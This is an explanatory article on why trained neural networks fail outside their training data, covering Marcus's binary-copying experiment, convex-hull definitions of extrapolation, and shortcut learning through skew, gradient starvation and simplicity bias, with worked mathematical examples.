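# Why trained neural networks fail outside their training data: narrow solutions and the limits of reuse

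## What is a solution that holds only near its training data?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers (the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, say) and returns another list (a score for "cat", a score for "dog"). A training procedure compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a set of examples and changes the weights a little at a time until the two agree. Even a network that performs very well on inputs like these examples can do badly on inputs unlike them. One explanation is that training has found a way of producing answers that works only for inputs close to the examples.

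### Loss, gradient descent and two kinds of test

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, write a three-layer network as a single formula, which with $x$ for the input reads

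$$f(x) = \sigma_3(W_3\,\sigma_2(W_2\,\sigma_1(W_1x+b_1)+b_2)+b_3).$$

The $W$s are tables of weights, the $b$s are biases and the $\sigma$s are activation functions. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

The loss $\ell$ is a number that measures how wrong one output is, for instance the squared difference between the output and the right answer. Averaged over the $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, it gives the training risk:

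$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases together. Gradient descent lowers this number step by step. For each weight it works out how the risk would change if the weight grew slightly, then moves the weight the other way, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \hat R(\theta)$, with $\eta$ a small step size. Backpropagation is the method for computing those changes through several layers.

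What a user of the network cares about is the test risk, the expected loss on new examples from some process $P$:

$$R_P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big].$$

An in-distribution test estimates $R_P$ with examples that come from the same process $P$ as the training data but that the training procedure never used. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test estimates $R_Q$ with examples from a different process $Q$. With enough data, a low training risk makes a low $R_P$ likely, but it guarantees nothing about $R_Q$, because the training risk doesn't depend on $Q$.

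A narrow solution is a learned way of producing answers that is right only in and around the region the training examples occupy, whereas a general solution stays right wherever the task stays the same. The two can have identical training risk and in-distribution test scores. Researchers use the term underspecification when many solutions score equally well in-distribution but differ elsewhere.

### Marcus's copying experiment

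The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives a small example in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He lists four training pairs and asks what output should follow 1111.

| Training input | Training output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |

People answer 1111. The rule "copy the input" gives that answer and fits every training pair, but "copy the first three digits and write 0" also fits every pair and gives 1110. (Marcus writes at one point that the last output digit in training is always 1, but this is a slip, since his table has 0 throughout.) Twelve of the sixteen possible inputs are missing from the table, and any choice of outputs for those twelve is consistent with the data, so there are $16^{12}$, or about 281 trillion, candidate functions. You can't even tell from the table whether the first output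 digit copies the first or the third input digit, because those two digits agree in every row.

Inputs ending in 0 are even when read as binary numbers, and inputs ending in 1 are odd. The copying rule and the write-0 rule give the same output on all eight even numbers and different outputs on all eight odd ones. Both rules therefore get a perfect score on an in-distribution test of even numbers, however many examples it uses.

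Marcus then trained a small network, with four inputs, a hidden layer and four outputs, on binary numbers ending in 0. Given 1111, it generally returned 1110. He uses the term "training space" for the region of possible inputs where the training examples cluster. Here the training space is the even numbers, and the network had learned a solution that worked only for those numbers.

The reason lies in the update rule. Let $u_{jk}$ be the weight from input digit $k$ to hidden unit $j$, so that $h_j = \sigma(\sum_k u_{jk}x_k + b_j)$. By the chain rule, the change to that weight on one example is

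$$\Delta u_{jk} = -\eta\,\delta_j\,x_k,$$

where $\delta_j$ measures how strongly the loss responds to the total input of unit $j$. In every training example $x_4 = 0$, so $\Delta u_{j4} = 0$ at every step. The weights leaving the fourth input keep the random values they started with. Marcus's name for this is input independence: what happens to the other inputs' weights has no bearing on these.

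The fourth output is 0 rather than something haphazard because its target is 0 in every training example, so training keeps pushing it towards 0. The update to the weights feeding an output unit depends on that unit's own error and on the hidden units' values, not on the right answers for the other three output digits. Marcus calls this second property output independence, and the two properties together training independence. When the input is 1111, the weights from the fourth input digit, still at their random starting values, change the hidden units' values a little, usually too little to move the fourth output away from 0.

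Output units influence one another indirectly, since they share a hidden layer. Marcus argues that this is not enough, because the network must still learn the connections from the hidden units to each output separately. In a follow-up experiment that supports his argument, he added a fifth input that switched the task between copying the four digits and inverting them (each 1 to 0 and each 0 to 1). He trained the network to invert all sixteen inputs but to copy only those ending in 0. The fourth input took both values often during training, yet the network still could not copy 1111, so untrained input weights cannot fully explain the failure.

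Marcus himself says that the probability of a 1 in the last place was exactly zero in the training data, and that the network extended this probability in a mathematically sound way. The network therefore did not malfunction.

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, repeated the demonstration with a network trained to copy 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. It correctly copied the unseen even inputs 1110, 1100 and 0110 but failed on the odd inputs 0011, 1001, 1101 and 1111, always giving an output that ended in 0. For 1101 he lists the output 1110, which is neither a copy of the input nor a copy with the last digit changed to 0, and may be a misprint. He reports that adding hidden layers or units does not help. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) independently studied a related task, recognising whether two patterns are identical. It found that the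 size of the hidden layer made no difference, but that changing the depth, activation function or data representation brought some improvement.

Brugiapaglia and colleagues turned the argument into a proof, using two-letter words. Words such as AA and GG are good, words such as AG are bad, and the letters Y and Z never occur in training. Let $L(D,w)$ be the rating that an algorithm trained on data $D$ gives to word $w$, and let $\tau$ swap Y and Z in second position. The swap leaves the training data as they were, $\tau(D)=D$. Suppose also that the algorithm is indifferent to relabelling, so that swapping the letters in both the data and the test word changes nothing. Then

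$$L(D,\mathrm{YZ}) = L(\tau(D),\tau(\mathrm{YY})) = L(D,\mathrm{YY}),$$

and the algorithm cannot rate YY above YZ. They show that networks trained by gradient descent from random starting weights meet the condition (strictly, the two ratings have the same probability distribution over random starts) when each letter has an input unit to itself, an arrangement known as one-hot encoding. In their experiments, networks with one, two and three hidden layers of 256 units showed no sign of the distinction under that encoding. When they coded each letter as a pattern of three active units out of 26, so that different letters could share units, the networks generalised in part.

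So the failure comes from the combination of network and encoding, as Marcus acknowledges. If a single unit's value represents the whole number, copying needs one weight equal to 1, and that solution works for every number.

### Elman's reply, and what weight sharing changes

The cognitive scientist Jeff Elman, in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, answered Marcus in 1998. He complained that "outside the training space" runs together two different demands. One is to cope with a familiar item in an unfamiliar role. The other is to cope with a feature that never varied in training at all, which is what Marcus's fourth digit requires, and Elman thought failure there both unsurprising and proper. Cats raised without horizontal stripes lack neurons that respond to them. People do not see infrared. Infants seem to beat networks on such tests, he added,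 because they bring experience from outside the laboratory. (Elman writes that the weights of an unused input tend towards 0, where Marcus has them never changing. For plain gradient descent the formula above bears Marcus out; Elman's version would need an added term that shrinks all weights. The input has no learned effect either way.)

Elman tested whether a network could handle a familiar word in an unfamiliar role. He trained it to predict the next word in 1,000 sentences from a small artificial language, chosen so that "boy" never appeared as a direct object. After 5,000 training trials, the predictions still followed the raw statistics. After 10,000, the network predicted "boy" as a possible continuation of "the girl talks to". The word had appeared in the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", and the hidden layer had come to represent them alike. With much longer training, the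 prediction faded.

Marcus replied that this was beside his point, because Elman's network had generalised inside the training space and the function was not one-to-one. In a one-to-one function, every new input requires its own new output. Marcus's own simulations of Elman's network failed on this kind of function. After training on "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", the network did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", even with prior training on sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket". The two sets of results are compatible. Predicting "boy" after "talks to" requires only knowledge of what kind of word belongs there, which a hidden layer can share between words, while the blicket sentence requires one particular word. However, Elman's analogies cast doubt on the lesson Marcus drew about people, because people never start with only sixteen strings of digits.

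The mathematics assumes that every connection learns from its own input alone, which isn't true of every network. Convolutional networks, which date from 1980 and became standard for images in the 2010s, apply one small set of weights at every position. If a single weight $w$ links each input digit to the output digit in the same place, its update adds up contributions from all of them, $\Delta w = -\eta\sum_k \delta_k x_k$. Training on the first three digits therefore also sets the weight used for the fourth.

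In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) trained networks on the sixteen even five-digit binary numbers and tested them on the sixteen odd ones. Over 100 runs, an ordinary one-layer network got 12% of the odd numbers right, while the same network with shared weights, as in convolution, got 100%. The second network can compute strictly fewer functions than the first, so the gain came from a restriction chosen by the designer. In the earlier *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) solved the task in four ways, including recoding 1 as 0 and 0 as 1, which they call a cheap hack. They point out that the odd numbers lie at right angles to everything in the training data, and that no unique correct answer exists in such a direction unless somebody supplies an assumption. Convolution supplies the assumption that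 all positions work alike, which people also make. Mitchell and Bowers observe that people would find the missing symbol hard to guess too if the task were to map each string to arbitrary symbols in scrambled order.

In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus equated his 1998 examples with what people now call distribution shift, and in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* he still blames the "localism" of training. The derivation above does not apply as it stands to networks that share weights. They may still fail outside the training space, but the cause would need to be shown separately.

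### Where does the extended training space end?

Most narrow solutions still work on some inputs outside the training data. For example, a network trained on the sine curve between −0.2 and 0.2 might learn, in effect, to return its input, since the sine of a number in that range is almost the number itself. This rule stays within 0.01 of the correct value out to about 0.39, nearly twice as far as the data reach, but at 3 it is off by 2.86. We can call the whole region where such a rule works the "extended training space", though this is not a standard term. It consists of the training space plus the surrounding inputs on which the patterns the network relies on still give right answers. In the copying experiment there are no such surrounding inputs, because the network's rule is wrong on every odd number.

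One alternative description is that networks work between their training points and fail beyond them. Marcus, for example, describes networks as interpolating within a cloud of points. "Between" is usually defined by the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. For two points the hull is a segment, and for three points that are not in line it is a triangle. A prediction inside the hull is called interpolation, and one outside it is called extrapolation.

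This definition fails in high dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the $N$ earlier ones unless $N$ exceeds roughly $2^{d/2}/d$. For $d=100$, that is about 11 trillion examples, and even a thumbnail photograph has thousands of dimensions. The problem remains when the points are features computed by a trained network. With 30 of the 512 features from a trained image network, 14% of test images fell inside the hull for MNIST (handwritten digits), 1% for ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes) and none for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Yet these test images come from the same distribution as the training data, and networks classify such images well.

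Moving an image into the hull can even make a network less accurate. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, found that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull, at a distance of 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter. When they replaced each image with the nearest point on the hull, a network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%.

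The same is true of Marcus's inputs, which are corners of a four-dimensional cube, because no corner of a cube lies in the hull of the other corners. By this test 1100, which his 2020 network copied correctly, is as much an extrapolation as 1111, which it got wrong. A looser boundary separates them. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) adds the affine hull, the whole flat line, plane or higher-dimensional space that runs through the points, and reserves "hyperpolation" for inputs outside even that. 1100 is in the affine hull of the 2020 training inputs because it can be built from them as 1010 − 0010 + 0100. No such combination yields a 1 in the last place, so 1111 is outside. But the affine hull is far too loose a boundary for photographs, because with enough varied images it includes nearly every possible arrangement of pixels, even random noise.

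Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed the conclusion of Balestriero and colleagues. He compressed the last hidden layer of several image networks with an autoencoder, a second network that squeezes data through a narrow layer and reconstructs them, and found that eight dimensions, sometimes four, preserved the original accuracy. In that compressed space, nearly all test images lay inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that common compression methods don't preserve which points are inside the hull and which are outside, so this part of the dispute depends on which space is the right one to measure in. His other finding depends less on that choice. With sixteen dimensions, about half the test images fell outside the hull, and distance to the nearest training example predicted errors much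 better than whether an image was inside the hull.

Distance from the training data is also an imperfect guide to where a solution holds. The inputs 1001 and 1100 each differ from the training input 1000 by one digit, but the network copied only 1100 correctly. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an everyday example. If the training data contains forks with three to five tines, a fork with six is close to the data in material, shape and lighting, but outside it in the number of tines, the one dimension that matters. How far a solution generalizes depends on which features it uses, and two networks trained on the same examples may use different ones.

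The definition above therefore refers to the patterns a network relies on as well as the position of the data. Similar definitions in the literature are more geometrical. Engineers who put a learned function inside an optimisation problem restrict the search to a "validity domain" where they trust the function, and *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses enlarging the convex hull of the data because the hull is too restrictive in high dimensions. Yousefzadeh and Mollick speak of extrapolation within the scope that the training set defines. An advantage of a boundary drawn from the data is that we can compute it beforehand, whereas we find the extended training space by testing. Saying that a network failed because an input lay outside that space therefore explains nothing until someone identifies the pattern that no longer held.

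A network's errors can be predictable even far from its training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) observed that as inputs move further from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the single answer that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. The steady 0 in Marcus's last digit is an example.

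### Overfitting, OOD failure and failure of reuse

People use the phrase "does not generalise" for at least three different problems in neural networks. One is overfitting, a gap between training risk and in-distribution test risk, where the network does better on its training examples than on new ones from the same source. The survey *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) presents suggestive evidence that overfitting accounts for errors on 20% or more of test cases for popular ImageNet classifiers. An ordinary held-out test detects overfitting, and it is not the subject here.

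OOD failure despite good test scores is harder to notice. $\hat R$ and $R_P$ are both low while $R_Q$ is high, so in-distribution testing cannot reveal the problem. The copying network is an extreme example, since it is right on every even number and wrong on every odd one. A drop in accuracy on new data is not always this kind of failure, though. Rohlfs separates cases in which only the inputs change from cases in which the rule linking inputs to answers also changes. When the rule changes, even a general solution to the old task will give wrong answers.

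Reuse means applying a trained network, or part of it, to a different training space, with or without further training on the new data (fine-tuning). It fails when the old weights don't help with the new data. A solution that fails OOD can still be a good starting point for fine-tuning. When Marcus's network is trained on some odd numbers, its idle weights begin to change, and it can still build on whatever it learned about copying the first three digits. The claim that narrow solutions cannot be reused therefore needs evidence beyond OOD failure.

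## Why does training favour a narrow solution?

Marcus's copying network was never trained on an input ending in 1, so it had no data from which to learn that case. But narrow solutions also arise when the data do contain what a general solution needs. Every training example may have two features that are each enough to classify it, only one of which still works outside the training data. A network can reach zero training error using either. Researchers call the unreliable feature a shortcut, and networks trained by gradient descent often rely on it.

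### A worked example with two features

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the background predicts the animal almost as well as its shape does. They simplify this to two numbers per example, with a label $y$ that is +1 or −1. The general feature $x_1$ (the shape) always equals $y$, and the shortcut $x_2$ (the background) equals some multiple of $y$ in training. Here we use a multiple of 3 and assume for now that the shortcut is right in every training example.

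Logistic regression is the simplest classifier that learns by gradient descent. It computes a score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, answers with the sign of $s$, and has the loss $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$. One example changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,\frac{1}{1+e^{ys}}\;y\,x .$$

The fraction only sets the length of the step. The direction is $yx$, which is $(1,3)$ for every example, whether $y$ is +1 or −1. Training that starts from zero weights therefore stays on the line $w = c\,(1,3)$, with $c$ growing. On the training data the score is $c(y+9y) = 10cy$, which always has the right sign. If we reverse the shortcut so that $x_2=-3y$, the score becomes $c(y-9y)=-8cy$, and every answer is wrong.

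The weights $(1,0)$ would have been right on both sets. Zero training error requires only $w_1+3w_2>0$. Classifying the reversed examples correctly also requires $w_1>3w_2$, but no training example tests that condition. Longer training doesn't help, because it increases $c$ without changing the direction of the weights. The weights never move in the direction $(3,-1)$ because no training example has any component in that direction, a cause similar to that of Marcus's idle weights.

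The shortcut's size makes its weight grow three times as fast and then multiplies that weight in the score, which produces the 9. If the shortcut were $0.5y$, training would give $c\,(1,\,0.5)$, the score after a reversal would be $0.75cy$, and every answer would be right. The update rule doesn't distinguish the real feature from the shortcut, so the same algorithm with the same loss finds a harmful or a harmless solution depending on the units of the input.

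### What a few exceptions change

Real shortcuts usually fail on some training examples. Suppose this one fails on 10% of them, so that $yx$ is $(1,3)$ for 90% of the examples and $(1,-3)$ for the rest. The shortcut alone then no longer gives zero training error.

In the long run, training does lead to a solution that ignores the shortcut. When a straight boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training example. This separator is given by the shortest weight vector for which $ys\ge 1$ on all the training data. Here the constraints are $w_1+3w_2\ge1$ and $w_1-3w_2\ge1$. Adding them gives $w_1\ge1$, so the shortest solution is $(1,0)$, which gives the shortcut no weight.

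The trouble is how long this takes. The formulas are cleanest for the exponential loss $e^{-ys}$, which Nagarajan and colleagues use in their main proof. With very small steps, and $t$ for the number of steps times the step size, the weights obey

$$\dot w_1 = e^{-w_1}\big(0.9\,e^{-3w_2}+0.1\,e^{3w_2}\big),$$

$$\dot w_2 = 3e^{-w_1}\big(0.9\,e^{-3w_2}-0.1\,e^{3w_2}\big).$$

At the start, $w_2$ grows 2.4 times as fast as $w_1$. It stops growing where the second bracket is zero, at $w_2=\ln(9)/6\approx0.37$, and is within 1% of that value by about $t=1.1$. The general weight $w_1$ grows without limit, but more and more slowly because of the factor $e^{-w_1}$. After about $t=1.1$, it roughly follows $\ln(1+0.6t)$.

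The classifier gets the rare examples right only when $w_1>3w_2$, which happens at about $t=3.3$, when $w_1$ passes about 1.10. Until then it gets all the common examples right and all the rare ones wrong, for a training accuracy of 90%. With the logistic loss, the rare examples stay wrong about three times as long, because the shortcut's weight $w_2$ first rises to about 0.58 and only later falls back towards 0.37.

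Even after the model classifies the exceptions correctly, the remaining shortcut weight can cause errors. Suppose the shortcut is reversed and ten times as large at test time, at $-30y$. The general weight $w_1$ must then exceed 11, which takes until about $t=98{,}000$. Each increase of a fixed size in $w_1$ multiplies the training time by the same factor.

### Statistical and geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues call this slow recovery the effect of a statistical skew: the examples in which the shortcut works outnumber the others, so they dominate the early updates. Their theorem covers linear classifiers with many general features. If the shortcut is right in a proportion $p$ of the training data, its share of the score relative to the general features' shrinks no slower than

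$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t},$$

up to a constant. At $p=0.5$ the numerator is zero and there is nothing to unlearn, and as $p$ approaches 1 the numerator grows without limit. A matching lower bound, also proportional to $1/\ln t$, shows that the slowness is real and not an artefact of a loose proof.

They also isolated the effect of frequency in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images, adding a shortcut that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. Then they duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplicates add no new distinct points, so the maximum-margin separator does not move, and any extra reliance on the shortcut must come from frequency. Both a fully connected network on MNIST digits and a ResNet (a standard deep image network) on CIFAR-10 became more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut.

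Geometric skew is the more persistent problem, because it affects the maximum-margin separator itself. It can arise in the two-feature example when the general feature is only $0.2y$ in some training examples (a cow half hidden by a fence, say) and the shortcut happens to be right in all of them. This is likely to happen by chance, since the few examples where the shortcut fails will include fewer hard cases than the many where it works.

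Using the general feature alone now takes a weight of 5, to bring $0.2w_1$ up to 1. Combining it with the shortcut allows a much shorter solution. The two binding conditions are $0.2w_1+3w_2\ge1$ for the hard cases and $w_1-3w_2\ge1$ for the exceptions, and the shortest weight vector that meets both is about $(1.67,\,0.22)$, with length 1.68. It classifies all the training data correctly. But when a hard case comes with its shortcut reversed, the score is $0.33y-0.67y$, which has the wrong sign, and further training will not correct it.

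In general, let $r$ be the weight length needed to separate the exceptions by general features alone, divided by the length needed for the whole training set. For a shortcut of size $B$ with weight $w_{\rm sp}$, the proof by Nagarajan and colleagues gives

$$B\,w_{\rm sp}\;\ge\;1-2\sqrt{r^2+\frac{1}{4B^2\lVert w_{\rm all}\rVert^2}},$$

where $w_{\rm all}$ is the shortest general-features-only solution for all the data. In the example $r=1/5$ and the bound is 0.59, against an actual value of 0.67. Reversing the shortcut takes away twice that amount from a margin of 1. The smaller $r$ is, the closer the bound comes to 1.

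Nagarajan and colleagues found evidence of this skew in real data. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, separating the classes takes larger weights as the number of images grows, so a small group of exceptions can be fitted with smaller weights than the whole set. They suspect this is because bigger samples include rarer and harder images. They then trained a linear classifier on one shortcut input plus enough random features of MNIST digits to separate the classes perfectly. As the shortcut's reliability in training rose from 50% to 100%, accuracy with the shortcut reversed fell steadily.

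A shortcut can also be invisible. In another of their tests, most photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, but the tint was unrelated to the animal. A ResNet still lost at least 20% of its accuracy when all the test images were greenish. They traced the loss to a correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels.

Earlier theories assumed harder tasks. In some, the general feature was noisy, so even the best possible classifier for the training data had to use the shortcut too. In others, the general feature was more complicated than the shortcut. The explanation based on the two skews needs neither assumption. For linear classifiers on these deliberately easy tasks, Nagarajan and colleagues also show that the shortcut does no harm when both skews are absent. They don't extend that claim to deep networks, where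 they expect other causes as well.

### Memorised exceptions and the margin argument

Training may favour shortcuts through the solution it converges to, and not only because it converges slowly. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on a linear task with a perfectly reliable feature and a shortcut scaled up by a factor $B$. The training loss fell to about $10^{-9}$, yet the classifier was less accurate than chance when the shortcut's relation to the label changed. A loss that small rules out training having got stuck. Slow recovery alone does not easily explain the result either. In the clean two-feature example, $w_1$ is about 20 by the time the loss reaches $10^{-9}$. The shortcut then contributes about 1.1 to the score, so it can no longer overturn an answer unless it is far larger than in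 training.

Puli and colleagues found that the classifier used the shortcut for the examples where it worked and overfitted to the rest. They attribute this to gradient descent's tendency to maximise the margin.

A small extension of the example shows how memorising can favour the shortcut. There are now ten training examples, and the shortcut is right in nine and wrong in one. Each example also has a private input, equal to 3 for that example and 0 for all others, which stands in for the accidental details that make every photograph unique. The weights $(1,0)$, with zero weight on the private inputs, still classify everything correctly, but they are no longer the shortest solution. The shortest solution now has length 0.56 instead of 1. It puts about 0.32 on the general feature, 0.17 on the shortcut, 0.39 on the exception's private input and 0.06 on each of the others, up to sign.

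The classifier has never seen the private details of a new example, so only the first two weights affect its score. If the shortcut is right, the score is $0.81y$. If the shortcut is reversed, the score is $-0.18y$ and the answer is wrong. The exception in the training data made a pure shortcut solution impossible, but memorising it took a shorter weight vector than giving up the shortcut. Starting from $(1,0)$, shifting a little weight to the shortcut shortens the vector in proportion to the shift, while memorising the exceptions lengthens it only in proportion to the square of the shift. So whenever the classifier can memorise at all, the shortest solution relies partly on the shortcut. How much it does so depends on the number of exceptions and the size of the inputs.

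### Gradient starvation

The fraction $1/(1+e^{ys})$ in the update rule falls from 0.5 at the start, when the score is zero, to 0.0067 when $ys$ reaches 5. An example that the classifier already gets right with confidence therefore contributes almost nothing to later updates, whichever feature made it right. If a shortcut has raised $ys$ for most examples, little gradient remains for learning anything else from them.

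Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They studied two features that differ in frequency, one present in every example of a class and the other in only some, and proved that the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, then made strength the central variable. They say that feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the trained network's response to feature 2:

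$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0 .$$

Here $s_1$ is the strength of feature 1 and $z_2^*$ is the response to feature 2 at the end of training. They prove that this holds whenever feature 1 is stronger than feature 2 and the two are slightly coupled, meaning that the same examples contain some of both. The proof treats a very wide network as a linear function of its weights, and covers two features and two classes with the cross-entropy loss (here, the logistic loss).

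The two-feature example shows the same kind of effect. A small penalty on large weights, $0.005\lVert w\rVert^2$, makes training converge to finite weights. With only the general feature present, its weight settles at 3.36. With the shortcut $3y$ added, which is right in every example, the general weight settles at 0.52. The general feature is as informative as before, but the shortcut has removed most of the error that would have trained it.

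They demonstrate this by training a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to classify points in a plane. In one arrangement the two classes interlock slightly, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. A small shift of the points then opens a gap of 0.1, enough for a straight boundary. After that shift the network separates the classes by the horizontal coordinate alone, with a boundary that runs very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training) and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

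In Colored MNIST, a larger dataset, the task is to tell whether a digit is below 5. The digit's tint agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time at test. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% at test. Starvation isn't needed to explain this result, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The digit's shape can therefore predict at most 75% of them, so any method that minimised training error would use the tint instead.

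The CelebA photographs make a better test. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. A ResNet-50 reached 94.61% accuracy on average but 40.35% on blond men, its worst group. Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced the usual penalty on weights with one on the size of the network's outputs, which their theory predicts will keep some features from blocking the learning of others. Worst-group accuracy rose to 83.24%. This supports the mechanism, but the scarcity of blond men also creates both of the skews that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, so the experiment doesn't separate the explanations.

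Pezeshki and colleagues retell a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows. In their view, learning the arrows is a problem only if the network doesn't learn chess as well. They add that starvation, in which the network ignores weaker features, can be useful because it protects against overfitting when the dominant feature still works on the test data.

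### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to rely on whichever features are easiest to learn. So far, a straight boundary has been enough for each feature, but experiments on simplicity bias use features that differ in complexity. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured an input's complexity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to get the best accuracy from that input alone. A linear input needs one piece. In a "5-slab" input, the two classes alternate in bands along the axis, so a classifier needs several pieces.

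One of their datasets combines a linear input with several 5-slabs. After training, they randomised one kind of input at a time and measured the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Randomising the linear input lowered the AUC to 0.5, the level of guessing, while randomising all the 5-slabs at once left it at 1.0. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all learned nothing usable from the complex inputs. Increasing the number of complex inputs made no difference.

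The networks can learn a 5-slab, but they don't use it when a simpler input is enough. In another dataset, where a single 5-slab was the simplest input and the others were 7-slabs, they relied on the 5-slab completely. A third dataset joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs in one image, with the digit as the simple part.

These datasets are artificial. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that experimenters had no general definition of a feature, so they had to build data in which the features were obvious. The paper gives a rigorous definition and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer. The slab datasets don't show whether photographs or text contain features of such unequal complexity, each sufficient by itself. The bias may also matter where no shortcut exists. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance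 Disparities* (2022) reports harm with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, because one group of examples is more complex for the network than another.

The bias often helps. A preference for simple functions is a common explanation of why networks with far more weights than training examples generalise at all. The bias is harmful when the simplest feature that fits the training data is not the one that defines the task.

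### Shortcut learning as a game between examples

All these accounts describe the average update over the training data. Most training, however, updates the weights after each mini-batch, a small random group of examples. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that this randomness determines which feature the network comes to rely on.

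One analysis treats each training example as a player in a game. It assumes that the network contains one subnetwork for the shortcut and another for the feature that matches the label exactly, called the core feature. An example's strategy is the subnetwork it mainly updates, and its payoff is the drop in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common among the examples, and occasionally an example switches strategy at random.

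Their payoff formula depends on how far training has strengthened each subnetwork and on how much the two interfere. Suppose the interference is a moderate 0.5, and training has so far strengthened the shortcut subnetwork to 0.4 and the core subnetwork to 0.02. If all examples strengthen the core subnetwork, each gains 1.18. If all strengthen the shortcut, each gains only 0.59, because the network already has much of the benefit the shortcut can offer. But if only one example strengthens the core subnetwork while the rest strengthen the shortcut, that example loses 0.59. With these numbers, the core strategy has the higher payoff only when more than 57% of the examples follow it.

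Li and colleagues prove that under full-batch descent, where every update uses all the examples, no example ends up following the core strategy as random switches become rare. With mini-batches, a few core examples can land in the same batch by chance and gain the full 1.18 there, whatever the other batches contain. The theorem shows that every example then ends up following the core strategy, provided that the dataset is large enough and this strategy has the higher payoff when every example follows it.

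The theorems make strong assumptions: two subnetworks that are already in place and share no units, strategies at constant angles to the updates, and a squared-error loss. Li and colleagues describe the link between their random groups and real mini-batches as approximate. The two-feature example also shows limits to the result. When the shortcut is right in every training example, each example pushes along $(1,3)$, so every batch size gives the same harmful direction. When the shortcut fails in 10% of examples, full-batch descent eventually goes to $(1,0)$, the opposite of what the full-batch theorem suggests.

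Their experiments on Colored MNIST are consistent with the theory but are limited evidence for it. Colour accounts for 25.43% of the variance in the images and digit class for 16.61%, which fits with colour leading early in training. Full-batch descent and batches of 128 both reached 100% training accuracy, after which the examples' gradients grouped by colour with full-batch descent and by digit with batches of 128. But the test accuracies, 97.10% and 98.06%, are in-distribution, where colour still helps, so the one-point difference is weak evidence about a reversal. Their direct measure of reliance on colour is more relevant. It fell as batches got smaller and rose when they added random noise to the images.

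One of their theorems states that a shortcut exists whenever a network's accuracy is strictly between 0 and 100%. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof uses the network's own predictions as the shortcut feature. The theorem therefore means only that an imperfect network makes mistakes.

### Is optimisation itself at fault?

In *Optimisation Is Not What You Need*, Ibias (2025) makes the much stronger claim that overfitting and catastrophic forgetting (losing an old skill while training on a new one) are inherent in any method that adjusts weights to minimise a loss. He concludes that researchers working on general intelligence should use other methods. If he were right, there would be little point in asking which features a network uses.

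His theorem on overfitting concerns a method that has solved the minimisation problem for one set of inputs and is then applied to a second set, whose minimisation problem is similar but not identical. He defines overfitting as failing to minimise the loss on the second set. In the proof, he supposes that one set of weights solves both problems and derives a contradiction from an earlier theorem, which states that solutions to different problems give the same outputs only if their weights are identical. The proof of that theorem relies on the assumption that different weights give different outputs on every input.

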